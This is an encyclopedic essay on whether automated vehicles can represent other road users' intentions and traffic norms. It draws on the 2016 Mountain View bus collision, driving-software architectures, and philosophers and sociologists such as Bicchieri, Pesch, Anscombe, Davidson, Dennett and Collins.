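# How automated vehicles represent norms and intentions

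## What a driving decision has to take into account

An automated vehicle uses software to make the driving decisions for all or part of a journey. Some already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project, had driven more than 200 million miles that way by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). These vehicles share the road with people, who get past one another largely by working out what the others intend to do and what each may fairly expect of the rest. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether software can represent such intentions and norms, or only the physical regularities that go with them.

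A slow collision in California illustrates most of what a driving decision has to take into account. On 14 February 2016 a Lexus running Google's driving software was heading east along El Camino Real in Mountain View, in a right-hand lane wide enough for two lines of cars. It signalled a right turn and moved towards the kerb to pass the cars waiting at a red light. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, so it stopped. After the light changed and a few cars went by on the left, the Lexus began to edge back towards the middle of the lane at under 2 mph while a public bus came up from behind. Google's test driver saw the bus in the mirror and believed it would slow or stop. About three seconds later the car touched the side of the bus, which was moving at about 15 mph. Nobody was hurt. These details come from Google's report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, reprinted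 in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016).

Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) gives the engineers' own account. The software had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield, because the car was ahead of it. The engineers supposed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. They then simulated the incident and thousands of variations on it, and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

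A driving decision has to take into account what the bus will do, what its driver intends, and who ought to give way, and answering one of these questions does not settle the other two. A driver may intend to stop but fail because the road is wet. Another may push through knowing that the other car has priority, and a driver who has priority may wait out of courtesy. Google's repair changed an estimate of what buses do, and the company's description of it does not address who ought to have given way. Google did accept "some responsibility", but it gave a causal reason, that there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. The same could be said of the bus. An independent claims adjuster was still assessing liability when the San Francisco broadcaster KQED covered the case in March.

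Slate's early commentary *The Trollable Self-Driving Car* blamed the crash on the software's inability to guess what the bus driver was thinking. The crash alone is weak evidence for this, because the test driver, who had an ordinary human understanding of other people, made the same wrong guess.

### How driving software reaches a decision

The classical design is a chain of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes roughly as follows. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and the vehicle works out its own position on a map. A perception module detects and classifies nearby objects and estimates where they are and how fast they are moving. A prediction module forecasts the path of each moving object over the next several seconds. The planner chooses the vehicle's own trajectory,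 its path over the same few seconds, and a control module turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. In Mountain View, the software detected the bus but predicted its path wrongly, and the planner acted on that prediction.

Planning usually has three stages. Path planning finds a route from origin to destination, behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre such as yielding or merging, and motion planning works out the exact movement. Uncertainty about other people enters mainly at the behaviour stage, where engineers frequently use Markov decision processes, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). Such a model contains the possible states of the road, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a score for each result. The planner picks the actions with the best expected score. A "partially observable"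 version also assigns probabilities to facts the planner cannot observe, such as whether a bus driver means to yield.

A much simplified version of the Mountain View choice shows where the three questions fit. Suppose waiting scores 0, a successful move into the lane scores *b*, a collision scores −*c*, and the bus will yield with probability *p*. Moving out then has an expected score of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which beats waiting only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *c* is a thousand times *b*, *p* has to exceed about 0.999. The formula represents what the bus will do as *p*, and the driver's intention matters only as evidence about *p*. The formula includes who ought to yield only if an engineer adds it, perhaps as a penalty for taking someone else's turn or as a flat ban on certain moves. The sizes of *b* and *c* are also value judgements, which somebody makes long before the journey.

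Since about 2024 much of the industry has moved towards end-to-end networks, which merge these steps. In the simplest form, one neural network takes in camera images and puts out steering and acceleration. Engineers train the whole network together, so an error in the final driving action also leads to adjustments in how the network processes images. When modules are separate, the prediction module can produce forecasts that the planner cannot effectively use, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Training everything together avoids this problem. Training usually begins with imitation of human drivers. Nebot and Berrio Perez think such systems feel natural to ride in because the network learns the implicit conventions of human driving along with the steering. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a related reason for dropping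 the modular approach in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, where he recalls finding that "codifying human values was really difficult".

End-to-end systems can still have internal structure. Guan and colleagues found that many influential ones keep intermediate descriptions of the scene, learned in order to improve the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that is trained end to end but keeps explicit objects and their attributes. One component both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory, which a separate layer then checks. The design affects how easily people can inspect what the software represents. An engineer can open a modular system and find the forecast for the bus, but a network that goes straight from pixels to steering may not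 hold that forecast in any single place.

### Causes, intentions, reasons and norms

A causal feature is a measurable fact, such as speed, distance or head direction, that helps predict what happens next. The bus's speed of 15 mph and the fact that it was a bus were both causal features. An intention is what a person is set on doing, for reasons they could give. Engineers often use the word just for a predicted manoeuvre or destination, so "the intention of the bus" may only mean "probably continues straight". A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action and that someone could offer to justify it. A norm is a legal or unwritten standard by which people can judge conduct right or wrong. A normative expectation is the belief that someone ought to do something, which differs from the prediction that they will. Google's test driver predicted that the bus would stop, but Google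 did not say whether the driver also thought it ought to.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a case that involves all of these. A police officer is using hand signals at the scene of a crash, and Waymo writes that the software must understand the intent of those signals. If the officer raises an arm to stop traffic, the position of the arm is a causal feature, and the officer's intention is for the cars to stop. Because of the norm that drivers ought to obey an officer directing traffic, the signal also gives them a reason to stop that outweighs a green light. A model might predict very accurately that cars stop when an officer raises an arm without representing the norm that they ought to stop.

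### Legal rules and unwritten conventions

Some norms of the road are laws. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) explains that legal norms are explicit, mandatory rules that the state lays down, with stated conditions, duties and penalties. Social norms are often unspoken, and usually no one can say when they began. People enforce them with praise and ridicule, and drivers also enforce them by honking.

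Traffic law leaves a good deal to these informal norms. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing lanes in dense traffic, where the law forbids a collision but does not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to open a gap. Human drivers also depart from the written rules. A driver stuck behind a car waiting to turn left may pass it on the right across a solid line, a minor offence that keeps traffic moving. An automated vehicle that waits a full three seconds at every stop sign may puzzle the people behind it. The paper concludes that automated vehicles need to understand the norms other drivers follow, not that they should break the law.

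Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, worked out a precise account of such norms in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. In S people's interests partly conflict, but everyone stands to gain if they cooperate. R is a social norm in P if enough people know that R exists and applies in S, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs:

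- enough others in P follow R in situations like S (an empirical expectation);
- enough others in P expect them to follow R, and perhaps stand ready to punish them if they do not (a normative expectation).

Bicchieri's "normative expectation" is a belief about what other people expect of oneself, as distinct from a simple belief that someone ought to do something. For some people this belief is enough, while others conform only if they also think they might be penalized. Because the preference to conform is conditional, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone follows it, if those who would follow it doubt that others do.

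Letting cars merge in turn where a lane ends fits the definition of a social norm well. Each driver would save a few seconds by closing the gap, but most let one car in as long as they think other drivers do the same and would resent a refusal. Bicchieri classes driving on the right as a convention instead, since nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else keeps right, and the "ought" in "you ought to keep right" is mainly safety advice. Driving on the right is also the law, so the same rule can be both a convention and a legal norm.

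Google's engineers used the term "social norm" for the practice that put their car beside the sandbags. Only weeks earlier, they had begun giving the software the ability to hug the kerb before a right turn, as human drivers do, so that traffic behind could pass on the left. The practice may also explain the bus driver's behaviour, since a driver who relied on it could fairly expect a car at the kerb to stay there and let the bus by. The software could position the car according to the practice, but its prediction that the bus would yield conflicted with what the practice entitles the driver behind to expect.

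Bicchieri gives some reason to hope that a system could learn such norms just by watching what drivers do. She argues that people tend to come to see what is usual as right, and that the "rights" they feel they have under a social norm have no deeper foundation than long habit. Common practice should then be good evidence of what drivers think they may expect. But she also denies that a norm is the same thing as a pattern of behaviour. Most people brush their teeth every morning, and they would do so whatever they expected of others. Prohibitions are even harder to learn by observation, because when a prohibition works there is nothing to see. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and claim a favour in return. A norm of reciprocity explains this behaviour, although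 an observer would have seen nobody obeying it. Records of vehicle movements have the same limitation. They show where cars went, but not the beliefs that made a gap or a pause the proper thing to do, so a system would need another source for those beliefs.

### Three things "represent" can mean

A system may represent a norm or an intention by carrying information about it, by using that information to guide action, or by understanding the norm or intention as a standard that others can hold the system to.

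A system carries information about something when its internal state varies with that thing, so that an observer could in principle infer the thing from the state. In early driving software, a programmer chose what to record about a nearby vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Newer systems instead learn a string of numbers for each object. Understanding AI suggests that the numbers for a pedestrian might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. If the numbers differ between people who are about to cross and people who are not, they carry information about crossing, whether or not any other part of the software uses it.

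A vehicle uses information only if that information affects what the vehicle does. One can test this by altering the information and seeing whether the trajectory changes. Traffic law affects Waymo's vehicles in this way, because the checking layer blocks a proposed path that would break a legal or physical limit. Google's 2016 repair similarly let a vehicle's size affect the forecast of whether it would yield.

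Understanding a norm as a standard involves other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises an account by Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors on which norms function to make us accountable to one another, so that we can praise and blame. Someone who understands priority at a junction in this way can notice when they have broken the rule, offer an excuse, and make a complaint or accept one as fair. This understanding differs from prediction when an expectation fails. If a bus does not stop, a system that predicted it would has made an error and should revise its estimate. A driver who thought that the bus ought to stop may also revise the estimate, but still hold that the bus driver did wrong. After the Mountain View collision, the software received a new estimate, while people at Google explained what had happened and accepted a share of the responsibility.

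Drivers don't have to think consciously about all of this at every junction. Bicchieri stresses that people mostly follow norms automatically, in response to cues in the situation, and become aware of the beliefs behind them only when something upsets those beliefs. Deciding quickly and without reflection therefore doesn't count against an automated vehicle. Its ability to respond when somebody objects is a harder test.

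Writers disagree about which of these abilities driving requires and which a machine could have. Udo Pesch, who works on the ethics of technology, argues that machines can use causes but not meanings. Others see driving as a social practice and think a driver can grasp its norms only by taking part and being answerable to the other participants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour, an approach he calls the intentional stance. Many engineers set that dispute aside and try to build vehicles that infer intentions from movement well enough to drive safely. Some engineers want to write norms as explicit rules, while others want a model to learn them from human driving and from language. Proponents of meaningful human control focus on the people who design and run the vehicle, and require that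 its behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to someone who can answer for it.

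## The argument that machines can use causes but not meanings

Udo Pesch set out his case in a short essay on his blog at Delft University of Technology. People explain one another's conduct in different ways, writes Pesch, in *Causes versus understandings*, and only one of these ways is any use for building a machine. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Some explanations of conduct cite causes, such as inherited instincts, conditioned reflexes and statistical regularities. Others cite meanings (how people understand a situation) and intentions (what they decide to do after thinking about the consequences).
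2. Engineers can automate behaviour only so far as it follows regularities.
3. Meanings and intentions are more than regularities, because people use them to justify what they did and to judge whether others acted rightly.
4. Engineers therefore cannot automate meanings and intentions.
5. Automating driving thus moves it out of the domain of reasons, where people can ask for a justification and get one, and into the domain of causes.

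Pesch writes that keeping a car safely on the road is hard, but that an engineer who knows the right regularities and has enough computing power can in principle do it. He asks whether people should want to travel in "meaningless systems". He considers the reply that society could still hold a developer, an operator or a user responsible, but doubts that this is enough, mainly because values built into a technical system are hard to change afterwards.

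### What meanings do for drivers

Pesch explains the loose word "meaning" by describing three functions. First, meanings let people coordinate. When two drivers meet where a lane ends, neither has to work out how the other sees the situation if both already see it as a matter of taking turns. Second, meanings help a person decide what to do in a new situation by comparing it with similar earlier ones. Third, meanings mark what is important, including which norms are right, and Pesch thinks this function may matter most.

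In this account, intentions are "a kind of mirror image" of meanings. A driver acts on an understanding of the situation and expects a certain outcome. Afterwards, other people can ask whether they share that understanding and whether the expectation was legitimate. The driver then has to give good reasons, and the culture and its institutions determine which reasons count as good.

Machines seem able to learn coordination and foresight from enough examples. Pesch replies that human expectations also come from analogies, creative hypotheses and half-understood superstitions, usually all at once. That may be true, but a network trained on millions of merges can also apply what it learned to a new merge, and the other drivers may notice no difference. The function of marking what is important is harder to learn from examples, because the number of drivers who cut in at the end of a lane does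 not determine whether they are right to do it.

Pesch also stresses that people can move an act from one domain to the other. Someone who hits another person while asleep is not to blame, and someone forced at gunpoint to steal from a bank bears no moral responsibility for the theft. People argue about such acts case by case. Suppose a driver runs a red light and says that the brakes failed. That cause seems to excuse the driver, until a mechanic reports that the warning lamp had been on for three weeks. The driver then has to explain why they kept driving. Pesch thinks that such re-examination must always be possible, and he fears that automation will end it.

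The weakest step in the argument is the claim that engineers can automate only regularities. Physical causes account for every operation in a computer, but they presumably account for every operation in a human brain too, and Pesch does not conclude that people have no intentions. He says that in daily life the different explanations of human behaviour are seamlessly intertwined. So the fact that a system runs on causes does not show that nothing it does has a meaning or a reason. Pesch needs a further argument that causal explanation is compatible with reasons in a person but not in a machine. He writes that an algorithm has no intentions and just follows its code, but this assumes the point in dispute. It also describes a learned network poorly, since no programmer wrote down what the network should do in each case.

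### Anscombe's question and Winch's rules

Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein had made a similar distinction in the 1950s and gave better reasons for it. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where a positive answer gives a reason for acting.

Suppose a driver stops in the middle of a quiet street and a passenger asks why. A driver who answers "To let her cross" gives a reason, so the stop was intentional. One who answers "That horn startled me" gives a cause, and one who says "I didn't realise I had stopped" rejects the question. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the muscle spasms people sometimes have as they fall asleep. A driver who answers "No particular reason" accepts the question but says there is little to report, so the stop still counts as intentional.

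The same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Anscombe's example is a man working a pump. He is moving his arm, operating the pump, filling a house's water supply and, because someone has poisoned the water, poisoning the people inside. His act is intentional under each description for which he can answer "Why?" by giving the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* notes that if he says he did not know he was pumping water, he was not intentionally pumping it. Similarly, a driver who pulls out may be pressing the accelerator, joining the traffic and forcing a cyclist to swerve. If she never saw the cyclist, only the first two were intentional, but a recording of the car's path would be the same whether she saw the cyclist or not.

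Anscombe also describes a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases do not match the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man did, whereas a mismatch with the detective's list is a mistake in the record. In modular driving software, the forecast of where a bus will go works like the detective's list, because any mismatch is a mistake in the forecast. The planned trajectory works more like the shopping list. When the car drifts away from it, the control module corrects the car. Driving software therefore has states that set a standard for its own movements, which is one thing an intention does. But Anscombe also requires that the shopper know what he is doing without observing himself, and that he be able to say what it is for.

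O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social" because it starts from a question one person asks another. The British philosopher Peter Winch took the social side further in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that all meaningful behaviour is governed by rules, and that people follow a rule only where it makes sense to distinguish a right way of acting from a wrong one, though they need not be able to state the rule. Winch also held that rules determine what counts as doing the same thing twice. Of a hundred drivers who slow down before the same junction, some may be giving way and others looking for a parking space. An observer who records these as a hundred instances of one regularity has mixed up two activities, and more measurements of the same kind may never separate them.

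Anscombe and Winch give good grounds for thinking that intentions and rules differ from patterns of movement. But neither shows that a machine cannot detect them, since the detective's list can be perfectly accurate. Pesch's conclusion covers three abilities, and a system could have one without the others. It may use people's intentions to predict what they will do, which requires attributing aims and beliefs to them. It may have intentions of its own. Or it may answer for what it did, by giving reasons that others can assess and by being open to their blame. A four-year-old who runs into the road after a ball intends to get the ball, and any attentive driver can use that intention to predict what the child will do next. But few people would ask the child to answer for a resulting accident as they would ask an adult.

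### Davidson's reply that reasons are also causes

In the early 1960s, many philosophers believed that reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives Donald Davidson the main credit for overturning that consensus. In a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) pointed out that an agent can have a reason for an act and perform the act, but not for that reason. For example, a driver who slows down before a crossing might want both to let a pedestrian go first and to look at a shop window. Either desire would make sense of slowing down. If only the first explains what she did, something must distinguish it from the second, and Davidson's answer is that the first caused her to slow down.

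In Davidson's theory, a person who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards acts of a certain kind and believes that the act is of that kind. The pro attitude may be a desire, a moral view or an attachment to a social convention. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason, and claims that it is the cause of the act.

One of Davidson's examples, taken from the philosopher A. I. Melden, is a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. Melden thought that calling this "signalling" explains the raised arm by placing it in a wider setting of rules and circumstances, and that causes have nothing to do with it. Davidson agrees that the new description helps us understand the act. But a driver could be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do so, and still raise his arm for a different reason. The setting shows that he had a reason to raise his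 arm, but not that he raised it for that reason.

Davidson names Winch among his opponents, who argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to signal and signalling are connected by their meaning. Davidson replies that people often describe events in terms of their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of sunburn, which counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though the exposure and the burn are separate events.

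This reply removes the sharp opposition between reasons and causes that Pesch relies on. An explanation can cite both, so showing that causes drive a vehicle does not show that the vehicle has no reasons. The reply also affects what Pesch says about excuses. Someone forced at gunpoint to rob a bank and an ordinary bank robber both act from causes. Acting from a cause does not by itself excuse anyone, so the gun excuses the first person because of the kind of cause it is.

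However, Davidson gives an engineer less help than one might expect. Pesch treats causes as regularities close to laws, and assumes that where there are causes there is something to program. Davidson denies that general statements linking reasons to actions can be sharpened into laws that support accurate prediction. Any causal claim implies that some law covers the case, but that law may use entirely different concepts from the claim. He imagines a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody should look for a law relating events reported on those pages, and a law about hurricanes and catastrophes is only slightly more promising. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* describes the view that reasons are causes, yet no strict laws predict mental events, as one of two leading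 themes in his work. A planner doesn't need strict laws, though, because it works with probabilities, and a rough generalisation about what drivers do when they want to turn may serve it very well.

The simplified planner for the Mountain View case contained a score for moving into the lane and an estimate that the bus would yield. Together these would cause the car to move and make the move look worthwhile, so they resemble the pro attitude and belief that form a primary reason. They do so only partly, because Davidson holds that a desire shows itself in ways other than the act it explains, including feelings and actions for which it is not a reason, whereas a number in a planner has only one function. His theory allows that a system built entirely from causes could have intentions, but it gives no particular grounds for thinking that today's vehicles do.

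### Deviant causal chains

Davidson himself found a serious difficulty in the causal theory. In a driving version of his example, a driver wants the car close behind her to back off and knows that a sharp tap on the brake would achieve this. The thought of doing something so dangerous unnerves her so badly that her leg jerks and her foot hits the pedal. Her desire and belief would make sense of braking, and they caused her to brake, but she did not brake intentionally. In Davidson's original version, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and is so shaken by the thought that he loosens his grip.

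Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain: the right mental states cause the right movement, but in the wrong way. In the braking case the chain goes wrong inside the driver. It can also go wrong outside. A driver flashes her headlights to invite an oncoming car to turn in front of her. The other driver does not notice, but the flash startles a pedestrian, who steps back from the kerb, and the other driver takes the chance to turn. The first driver got the result she wanted, and her signal caused it, but she did not succeed in waving the car through. (Davidson borrowed a bloodier case from Daniel Bennett, in which a gunman misses his victim and the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that tramples him.)

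For causal chains that go wrong outside the agent, a promising repair is to require that events follow the agent's plan, at least roughly. Chains that go wrong inside the agent are harder to fix, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes several attempts. Some philosophers require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require the movement to be sensitive to new information. Davidson's climber fails this test because he would have opened his hands in the same way even if he had noticed that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. Harry Frankfurt holds that the relevant mechanism has to guide the movement as it happens, not just start it. None of these repairs has won general agreement. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causation, and some philosophers take the failure as evidence that the whole approach is mistaken.

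Machines can meet much of the requirement of guidance. Suppose a planner decides to stop for a pedestrian, the extra computation overheats a processor, and the fault triggers an emergency stop. The planner's decision caused the car to stop, and the pedestrian was safe, but the car was not carrying out the plan. It would have stopped even if the pedestrian had turned back. In normal operation, by contrast, the control module compares the car's movement with the planned trajectory many times a second and adjusts the brakes accordingly. An engineer can use the vehicle's records to tell these cases apart, probably more easily than a psychologist can tell a nervous jerk from a decision. So in machines, too, there is a difference between a movement that a state guides and one that it merely triggers. It remains unclear whether the guiding state is an intention or only something that plays a similar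 role.

Other philosophers meet Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. They hold that an explanation by reasons states the purpose of an act, and that one finds the real purpose by asking what would have happened in other circumstances. If the driver at the crossing would still have slowed down with the shop closed, but would have driven on without the pedestrian, then she slowed down for the pedestrian. One can test an automated vehicle in the same way by changing the scene. A vehicle that passes shows that it responds to the pedestrian. Defenders of this view would still ask whether the vehicle has purposes at all, since a door with a motion sensor passes a simple version of the test.

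### Dennett's predictive strategy

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance ignores those details and assumes that the system will do what its designers built it to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven. An observer who takes the intentional stance decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

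This method suits the case of the bus driver in Mountain View. The driver could presumably see a Lexus standing by the kerb in front of some sandbags, and the light had turned green. Bus drivers want to keep to their timetables and avoid collisions. A driver who believed that the Lexus would stay put would keep going, while one who believed that it was about to pull out would slow down. The forecast of what the driver will do therefore depends on the driver's belief, even if every position and speed is the same. Google's engineers reasoned this way after the accident, but their repair gave the software only a simpler generalization about large vehicles.

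Dennett does not think the strategy always works. It starts with an assumption of perfect rationality, which is then revised downwards, and it assumes that people know whatever relevant facts they have had the chance to learn. A driver looking at a phone is an exception to the second assumption. The strategy also tends to narrow the possibilities without singling one out. In chess, it may reduce dozens of legal moves to half a dozen plausible ones. Dennett thinks that when a person's beliefs contradict one another, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. A driver who signals left while drifting right may be an example.

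He nevertheless insists that the patterns people find with the strategy are real. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and her side of the conversation reveals that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will stop in the drive by then and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of events, including the car slowing at an intersection five miles away and so avoiding another vehicle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian. If the Martian sees only particles, it misses a pattern that would have held through many different routes, speeds and near misses.

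If Dennett is right, a machine can use intentions to predict what other road users will do. Attributing beliefs and goals to them is a procedure with steps, and nothing in his description of it requires the predictor to be human. Pesch seems to rule this out when he says that automation can rely only on causes. However, the beliefs that Dennett says an agent "ought" to have are those that would be rational in its position, and this standard does not determine who has priority at a junction. A predictor could add the bus driver's belief that the Lexus ought to wait, and forecast accordingly, without assessing whether the belief was correct.

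Dennett also addresses whether the machine has intentions of its own. A system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in detail is, in his words, "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". A lectern does not qualify. One can predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but this adds nothing to what everybody already knew. Dennett is willing to entertain the idea that a thermostat has a few beliefs, but it has no concept of heat, and the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. As its connections to its surroundings multiply, it fits fewer other roles, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and this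 room. An automated vehicle, which combines several kinds of sensor with a map and adapts its behaviour to hundreds of moving objects, is a long way up this scale.

Predictive success will not persuade readers who already think that intentions require something more, such as consciousness. Dennett had earlier allowed for this view in *Brainstorms* (1978). In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he says that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires. A vehicle could qualify today in that modest sense, and little would follow about its mind. Under his bolder claim of 1981, the vehicle does have intentions, but only if one accepts his account of what a belief is.

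### Answering for a decision

Dennett applies his strategy of treating things as rational agents to clams, which will not open again until they are "convinced" that danger has passed. Since nobody asks clams to justify what they do, being predictable as a rational agent is evidently not enough to make a system answerable. Davidson's theory does not supply the missing condition either. He writes that every explanation by reasons justifies the act in one rather "anaemic" sense, because there was something to be said for it from the agent's point of view. A driver who races through a crossing to save ten seconds is justified in that sense, but the people on the crossing want to know whether saving ten seconds was a good enough reason.

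Some driving models now write explanations of what they do. If such a model reports that it stopped because a pedestrian was about to cross, it has given the right kind of reply to Anscombe's question. But on Davidson's account, the reply is true only if the pedestrian really was why the car stopped, and a system might generate a plausible sentence by a process that had no influence on the brakes. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson describes someone who gives Charles poison, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and who is wrong about which motive led them to do it. Human drivers who explain themselves after a crash may make the same mistake, so an occasional false explanation does not distinguish machines from people.

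A true explanation would still leave out much of what Pesch has in mind. If a driver gives a poor reason, other people can tell her so, and she may apologise, pay for the damage or drive differently out of shame. People can also criticise a vehicle's reason, but at present its engineers have to accept the criticism and change the software. *The knowledge of causes and the secret motions of things*, a chapter on interpreting road accidents, observes that giving meaning to an accident is already difficult with traditional cars and will be harder when the car is a robot.

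Even so, Pesch goes too far in concluding that automated driving leaves the domain of reasons. After the Mountain View collision, people could ask why the software expected the bus to yield and whether that was sensible, and Google's engineers could reply. The law may decide which of the people behind a vehicle has to give such replies. The engineers had formed their reasons earlier, and those reasons were more general than a driver's would be. They could defend an estimate of how often buses yield, but they had not considered this particular bus and these sandbags. The test driver had, and could answer for the decision not to take over.

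## The argument that driving is a social practice

Some sociologists and philosophers doubt that general reasons can replace a driver's judgement about a particular bus and a particular heap of sandbags. In their view, road users settle what a movement means among themselves, on the spot, so no list of features can capture it in advance. A car that stops short of a junction may be giving way or may have stalled. Other drivers work out which from what the car did a moment earlier, the kind of street and how the car reacts to them. Winch had already argued that identical movements can belong to different activities. Later writers drew conclusions about what machines can do, and some of them filmed traffic.

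### Actions that people vary to suit the situation

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch sorted actions by whether people vary the way they carry them out. People perform a mimeomorphic action, such as changing gear, in much the same way each time, and nobody would object if every gear change were identical. They vary a polimorphic action, such as merging, to suit the social situation. A driver merges on a clear motorway by speeding up, in a jam by edging forward until someone leaves room, and beside a funeral procession perhaps by waiting until the last car has gone by.

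A machine can reproduce a mimeomorphic action by copying the movements, even without understanding what they are for. A polimorphic action has no fixed set of movements to copy, so an imitator has to know which differences between situations matter to the people in them. Collins thinks only a member of their society can know this.

### The bicycle in traffic

Collins later used cycling to make the point. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who popularised the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot tell, had given a formula for staying upright. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer towards that side in a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/α, where *v* is the speed. Nobody can ride by working this out, but Collins remarks, in a passage quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, that a robot with faster reactions might. He calls a cyclist's sense of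 balance somatic tacit knowledge. People can't describe it because of how human bodies and brains work, and a machine without those limits may be able to balance by other means.

Riding in traffic also takes what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. In a passage reprinted in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, he writes that this knowledge belongs to the community and individuals only "borrow" it. No single driver decides what a flash of the headlights means, just as no single speaker decides what counts as correct English. The unspoken conventions of traffic differ between places and periods. In his discussion of cycling, which Knowledge Problem also reprints, Collins concludes that they are "unknowable to any entity but humans".

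His early fieldwork helps explain why he emphasizes human contact so much. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial by talking to people who already knew how. Some also copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its length mattered. If scientists can pass on a feature that none of them understands, a network trained on human driving might pick up a convention in the same way.

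*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins confuses knowledge with the task it is for. The robot on the bicycle shows something about the task of balancing, but nothing about how a human cyclist knows how to balance. This objection also weakens his claim about traffic, because a machine might do what the conventions require even if only humans can know them. According to Turner's summary in *Introduction*, Collins himself accepts that a machine can take over a person's job while working quite differently inside. Read literally, his claim implies that no machine could travel safely among human road users, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's driverless mileage. A weaker claim may still hold, namely that a vehicle could avoid collisions and yet keep misunderstanding the people around it. Mileage doesn't measure such misunderstandings, so researchers have looked at individual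 encounters.

### How people read one another in the street

Many of these researchers work in ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how ordinary people make their actions intelligible to one another. They film encounters and analyze them moment by moment. Nissan hired a group of social scientists to do this for its automated vehicles. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, 2016) describes fixed cameras at city intersections, interviews with passers-by and journeys alongside people who later commented on their own recordings. The team filmed human traffic, and the paper doesn't give the number of hours or encounters, so its episodes serve as illustrations.

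In one episode, two women walk up to an intersection and step into the street as if to cross. One slows down and looks left, the other looks where her companion is pointing, and both halt at the edge of the road. The driver who has been waiting for them drives on. A forecast based on their speed and direction a second earlier would have shown them crossing, but the driver saw that they were together and were working out where to go. In another episode, a woman takes a large step into the road behind a parked car. A human observer sees a driver walking round to the door of her own car, though she would be a possible hazard if treated only as a moving object.

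Nissan's engineers asked for diagrams showing when a pedestrian changes from "waiting" to "crossing". Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin found these very hard to produce. They could break a pedestrian's behaviour down into posture, gaze and position, but this breakdown might not help with the next pedestrian, who would do the same thing differently.

Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin had more success with a practice they called piggybacking. At an American four-way stop, cars should cross in the order in which they arrive. Suppose a blue car arrived before a yellow one, but a red car crossing the junction is in the blue car's way. The yellow car's driver crosses out of turn while the blue car is blocked, and other drivers accept this. The engineers took up piggybacking eagerly because their software already represented the order of arrival and whether a path was clear. So at least some unspoken conventions can be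 described well enough to program, contrary to Collins's strongest claim. The women at the kerb were harder because the software had no category for two people deciding together. In 2016, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin assumed that engineers would have to specify such situations in advance. They mentioned machine learning only in a note, where they denied that it amounts to judgement.

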